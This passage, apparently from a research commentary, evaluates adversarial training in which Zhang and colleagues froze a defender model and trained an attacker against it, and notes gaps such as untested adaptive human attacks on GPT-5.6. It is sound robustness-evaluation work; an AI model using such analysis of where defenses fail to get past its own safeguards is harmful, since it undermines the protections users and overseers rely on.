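The last column shows the results of the test that exposed the weaknesses of the Go programs. Zhang and colleagues froze their final defender and kept training an attacker against it, but the attacker's success rate never rose above 0.59%. That is encouraging, though loss of gradient may have kept the attacker from improving. The attacker also shared the defender's base model, and Zhang and colleagues note that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses this one missed.

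The reported results of these experiments include no test in which people tried to break the final defender. Recorded human attacks are useful, but the people who wrote them were targeting earlier models and could not adapt to the new defender's behavior. GPT-5.6's perfect score against these attacks does not show how well it would do against the same people if they could try again.
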